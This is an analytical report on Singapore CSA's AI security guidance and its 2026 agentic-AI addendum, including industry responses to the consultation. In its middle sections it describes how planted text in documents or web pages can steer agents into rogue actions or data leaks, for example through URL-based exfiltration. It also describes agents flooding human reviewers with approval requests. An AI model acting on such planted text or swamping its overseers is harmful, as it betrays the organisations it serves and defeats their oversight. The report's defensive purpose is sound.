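The NCSC and CISA tell providers to monitor and log inputs. CSA says only that system owners "may wish to" do so, because third-party providers may not log inputs, for privacy reasons. None of CSA's other 13 recommendations uses such weak wording.

The gap CSA identified matters because a buyer that assumes its supplier is keeping records may discover after an attack that none exist. Whether the buyer can keep its own records depends on how it uses the model. A company that runs its own chatbot and calls a model through an API can record each prompt before sending it on. If employees instead type directly into the supplier's website, the company may have only the logs that the supplier chooses to share. The 2023 recommendation on free audit logs would help in that case, but it is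 among those CSA left out.

Privacy is a problem for buyers as well. Customers may type medical details or account numbers into a chatbot, and a company that stores those prompts has to protect them. CSA mentions privacy only as a reason suppliers may not keep logs. It gives system owners no advice at this point on what to record or how long to keep it, though it lists logs among the assets they should secure.

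The Companion Guide is firmer, because control 4.1.1 is to monitor inputs for possible attacks and suspicious activity, without the words "may wish to". Monitoring may not create a record, since a filter can block a suspicious prompt without saving it. However, the system manager in Loh's example reviews log files for signs of attacks that got past the filter, so the organisation must keep those files. An organisation that copied the example would have at least some records to investigate, while one that read only the 2024 Guidelines could reasonably decide not to log inputs.

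## How the guidance was extended to AI agents

In early 2025, a British government guide for developers in Britain cited CSA's own AI guidance. The guide, written by Sotiropoulos to help implement Britain's voluntary code on AI cyber security, lists CSA's 2024 Guidelines alongside the British-led 2023 Guidelines that Singapore had endorsed. The recognition was modest, since listing a document does not mean adopting its advice.

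In February 2025 CSA also co-signed a French-led paper on cyber risk in AI. It then extended its own guidance to agentic AI, systems that plan and take actions with tools under limited human direction.

### Why agents strain the earlier advice

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its instructions and chooses a tool, such as a web search or a database query. Ordinary software runs the tool with whatever permissions the agent has, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses its next step. Any of these results may contain text written by an attacker.

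If hidden instructions in a document mislead a chatbot, it gives a bad answer, which a person may notice before acting on it. An agent that reads the same document might send an email or change a record itself. An attacker who can get text to an agent with access to a customer database doesn't need the database password.

Conventional security controls only partly protect AI agents. An access control can check whether an agent may open a file, but not whether the agent is opening it for the user or because of a sentence planted in a web page. *Securing Agentic AI: A Discussion Paper*, which CSA wrote with FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, describes conventional controls as necessary but not sufficient for agents. It also identifies open problems that need more investment.

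The 2023 advice to restrict what AI components can do suits agents well, but CSA had given it no heading in the 2024 Guidelines.

### The draft and the final version

CSA extended its guidance to AI agents with *Securing Agentic AI*, an addendum to the 2024 Guidelines and the Companion Guide. It released a draft on 22 October 2025, and Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of cybersecurity, announced it at that year's Singapore International Cyber Week. The consultation ran for ten weeks, until 31 December. CSA published the final version on 17 June 2026, five and a half months after the consultation closed, compared with only a month for the 2024 Guidelines.

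The Addendum supplements the earlier documents, and CSA intends system owners to read all three together. It keeps their two principles of starting with a risk assessment and covering the system's whole life. It also keeps most of their limits, including the exclusion of AI safety, according to a summary of the final version by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

CSA groups the threats to agents by origin. Some are classical cybersecurity risks, some come from the agent's language model, and others are new and specific to agents. The two main dangers are "rogue actions", in which an agent performs unintended or harmful tasks, and the disclosure of sensitive data after an attacker manipulates the agent.

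The definition of rogue actions, as Baker McKenzie gives it, does not require an attacker. An agent that misunderstands a request and deletes the wrong records has performed an unintended and harmful task, although many people would call that a safety failure rather than a security failure. The overlap is useful in practice because a limit on what an agent can delete works equally well against attacks and mistakes, and an organisation may not know which occurred until it has investigated.

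### Mapping an agent's workflow

The Addendum adds four considerations to the risk assessment. The system owner assesses how autonomous the system is, models the threats to its workflow, identifies the risks that come with its capabilities, and chooses additional controls to match.

CSA illustrates the method with use cases that include coding assistants, automated client onboarding and automated fraud detection. A bank's onboarding agent, for example, might read application forms and scanned documents, search the web for news about each applicant, check a sanctions list, and then either open an account or refer the case to staff.

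The bank would first work out which decisions the agent makes alone. If the agent opens accounts itself, a criminal who tricks it gets a bank account, whereas if an employee approves every account, the trick produces only a bad recommendation.

Next, the bank would draw the workflow from receiving the form to opening the account, marking where information enters, where it passes between components and where the agent acts. The diagram shows where an attacker could get in. The applicant controls the form and the documents, and anyone can publish a web page for the agent to find. The sanctions list is much harder for an outsider to alter, so the bank can trust it more.

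The draft also introduced "taint tracing" for this step, a technique long used to find flaws in ordinary software. Programmers mark data from an untrusted source as tainted, follow it through the program, and look for places where it reaches a sensitive operation without a check. In the bank's case, text from an applicant's PDF enters the model, and the model's output then reaches the function that opens accounts. The bank needs a check somewhere along that path. For example, it could program the function to refuse any application unless a clear result has come directly from the sanctions database.

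Tracing is harder with a language model than with ordinary code, where a programmer can often show that one piece of input never affects a particular result. One hostile sentence could influence anything the model writes afterwards. If the bank applies this reasoning strictly, it has to treat all the agent's later output as tainted, and the label no longer helps it decide what to check first. One remedy is to split the work, so that the component that reads web pages cannot open accounts and can pass on only a few fixed fields.

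The third consideration is what the agent's capabilities allow it to do, alone and in combination. An agent that can read customer records is unlikely to leak them if it has no way to communicate with outsiders, but one that can also send email could send the records to an attacker. Web access alone may be enough to leak them, because an agent can put private data into the address of a page it requests. The bank might miss these risks if it assessed each tool separately.

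### Choosing the controls

Most of the controls also appear in the earlier guidance. Baker McKenzie lists supply chain security, access controls, separation of environments, checks on inputs and outputs, hardening of models and systems, human oversight, and continuous logging and monitoring. With agents, an organisation applies these controls in more places, because something can go wrong at many more points than with a chatbot.

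For the bank, access control would mean letting the agent create a new account but not browse existing customers' accounts. Output checks would include rejecting a date-of-birth entry that is not a date. The logs would have to record every tool the agent used and what each one returned, since an investigator could not tell from the final decision alone which document had misled the agent.

The right mix of controls depends on the system. A coding assistant reads software written by strangers and may run commands on a developer's computer, so confining it to an isolated environment is very important. A fraud detector may have to act on a payment within seconds, which leaves little time for a person to approve each decision. CSA chose examples with different levels of autonomy, and Baker McKenzie concludes that no single solution fits every organisation. The firm advises organisations to reassess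 their controls periodically and after significant changes to a system.

The Addendum also partly fixes a weakness in the 2024 Guidelines, which gave buyers more of the work without telling them to ask suppliers for help. Many organisations will rent an agent as an online service and be unable to change its design. Baker McKenzie explains that the threat modelling and risk assessment can help these buyers raise specific security concerns with the vendor and ask for mitigations or information about existing controls.

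Advice to map the workflow is more useful than general advice to choose a trustworthy supplier. A bank that has mapped its workflow can ask a specific question that the vendor can answer, such as whether the agent's web-reading component can reach customer records. But the vendor can decline to answer, and if it doesn't disclose how the agent works inside, the bank will have to guess at parts of the map.

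### What companies asked CSA to change

Two published responses to the consultation were supportive. In its *Request for Comment Response* (2025), CrowdStrike called the draft "timely and well-founded" and welcomed its focus on what agents can do. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in companies taking these risks seriously.

The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, which represents nearly 650 companies, wrote to CSA's chief executive, David Koh, on 30 December. The chamber's *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025) contains no real objections. It begins by commending CSA and welcoming the agency's explicit confirmation that the Addendum is an informational supplement, not a mandatory document. The rest is mostly requests for more detail.

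In its most technical request, the chamber asked how companies should identify and follow tainted data without building new, resource-intensive systems, and how important this taint tracing was compared with other controls. It also asked how to decide which data to trust and which operations are critical, since the answers vary by industry and company size. These were fair questions, because the "tainted" label can quickly spread to everything a model writes. The chamber suggested building on methods that companies already use, such as classifying data by sensitivity.

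The chamber also asked what counts as "adequate" human oversight, especially for irreversible decisions and for agents that act faster than people can follow. It was commenting on a passage about a threat that OWASP calls "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", in which an attacker, or just a busy agent, produces so many approval requests that the reviewer stops reading them properly. Adding more approvals can therefore make oversight worse. A sensible rule would be to save human approval for actions that are hard or impossible to undo, such as sending money abroad, and to put automatic limits on the rest. The chamber also proposed regular penetration testing, particularly after new versions, in which hired experts try to break into the system.

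On personal data, the chamber wanted CSA either to align its advice with "existing cyber trust certifications" instead of setting new requirements for agents, or to explain the specific risks that agents pose to such data. It also recommended citing ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The standard would help a company show that it has assigned responsibilities and keeps records, but it would help less with the decisions the Addendum is meant to guide, such as whether a particular agent should be able to read a particular database.

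The chamber asked for firmer definitions but also warned against "overly prescriptive mandates". The two are compatible, because CSA could use its worked examples to show what adequate oversight looks like without requiring anyone to copy them. But customers and auditors can come to expect companies to meet a clear definition even when the guidance is voluntary, so companies that ask for precision may end up with less freedom than a vague term gave them.

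### What changed, and what is binding

It is unclear how far CSA met these requests. CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), the web page for the final version, acknowledges contributions from industry, government and international partners but lists no changes. It describes the Addendum almost exactly as CSA described the draft, with the same two parts, on risk assessment and controls, and the same three use cases. CSA therefore probably kept the draft's overall structure and confined any revisions to the details.

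Baker McKenzie's summary of the final version does not mention taint tracing, ISO 42001 or a test for adequate oversight. This is only weak evidence that CSA rejected the chamber's requests, because the summary is short and could easily have left out a few added paragraphs. The firm's advice to reassess controls after significant changes is close to what the chamber wanted on testing, though it doesn't specify penetration tests.

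The measures in the final Addendum are still voluntary, which was the first feature the chamber had praised. Baker McKenzie notes that they may not suit every organisation. A company in Singapore that gives an agent access to its customers' records can skip the workflow map without breaking any rule in the Addendum, but laws such as those on personal data still apply.
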